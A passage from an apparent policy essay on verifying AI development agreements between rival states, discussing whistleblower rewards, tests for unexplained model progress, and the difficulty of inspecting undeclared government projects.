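- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, governments might also have to offer asylum to an informant's family.
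- **Tests for unexplained progress.** If a model improves more than its developer's declared research can account for, inspectors have a reason to look for hidden work.

The last method would be especially useful to a rival deciding whether to keep pacing, because it could expose a secret lead without revealing how anyone achieved it. But all four methods work best on organisations that have declared themselves. To inspect a secret government project, inspectors would need the right to enter sites that the state had not listed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.
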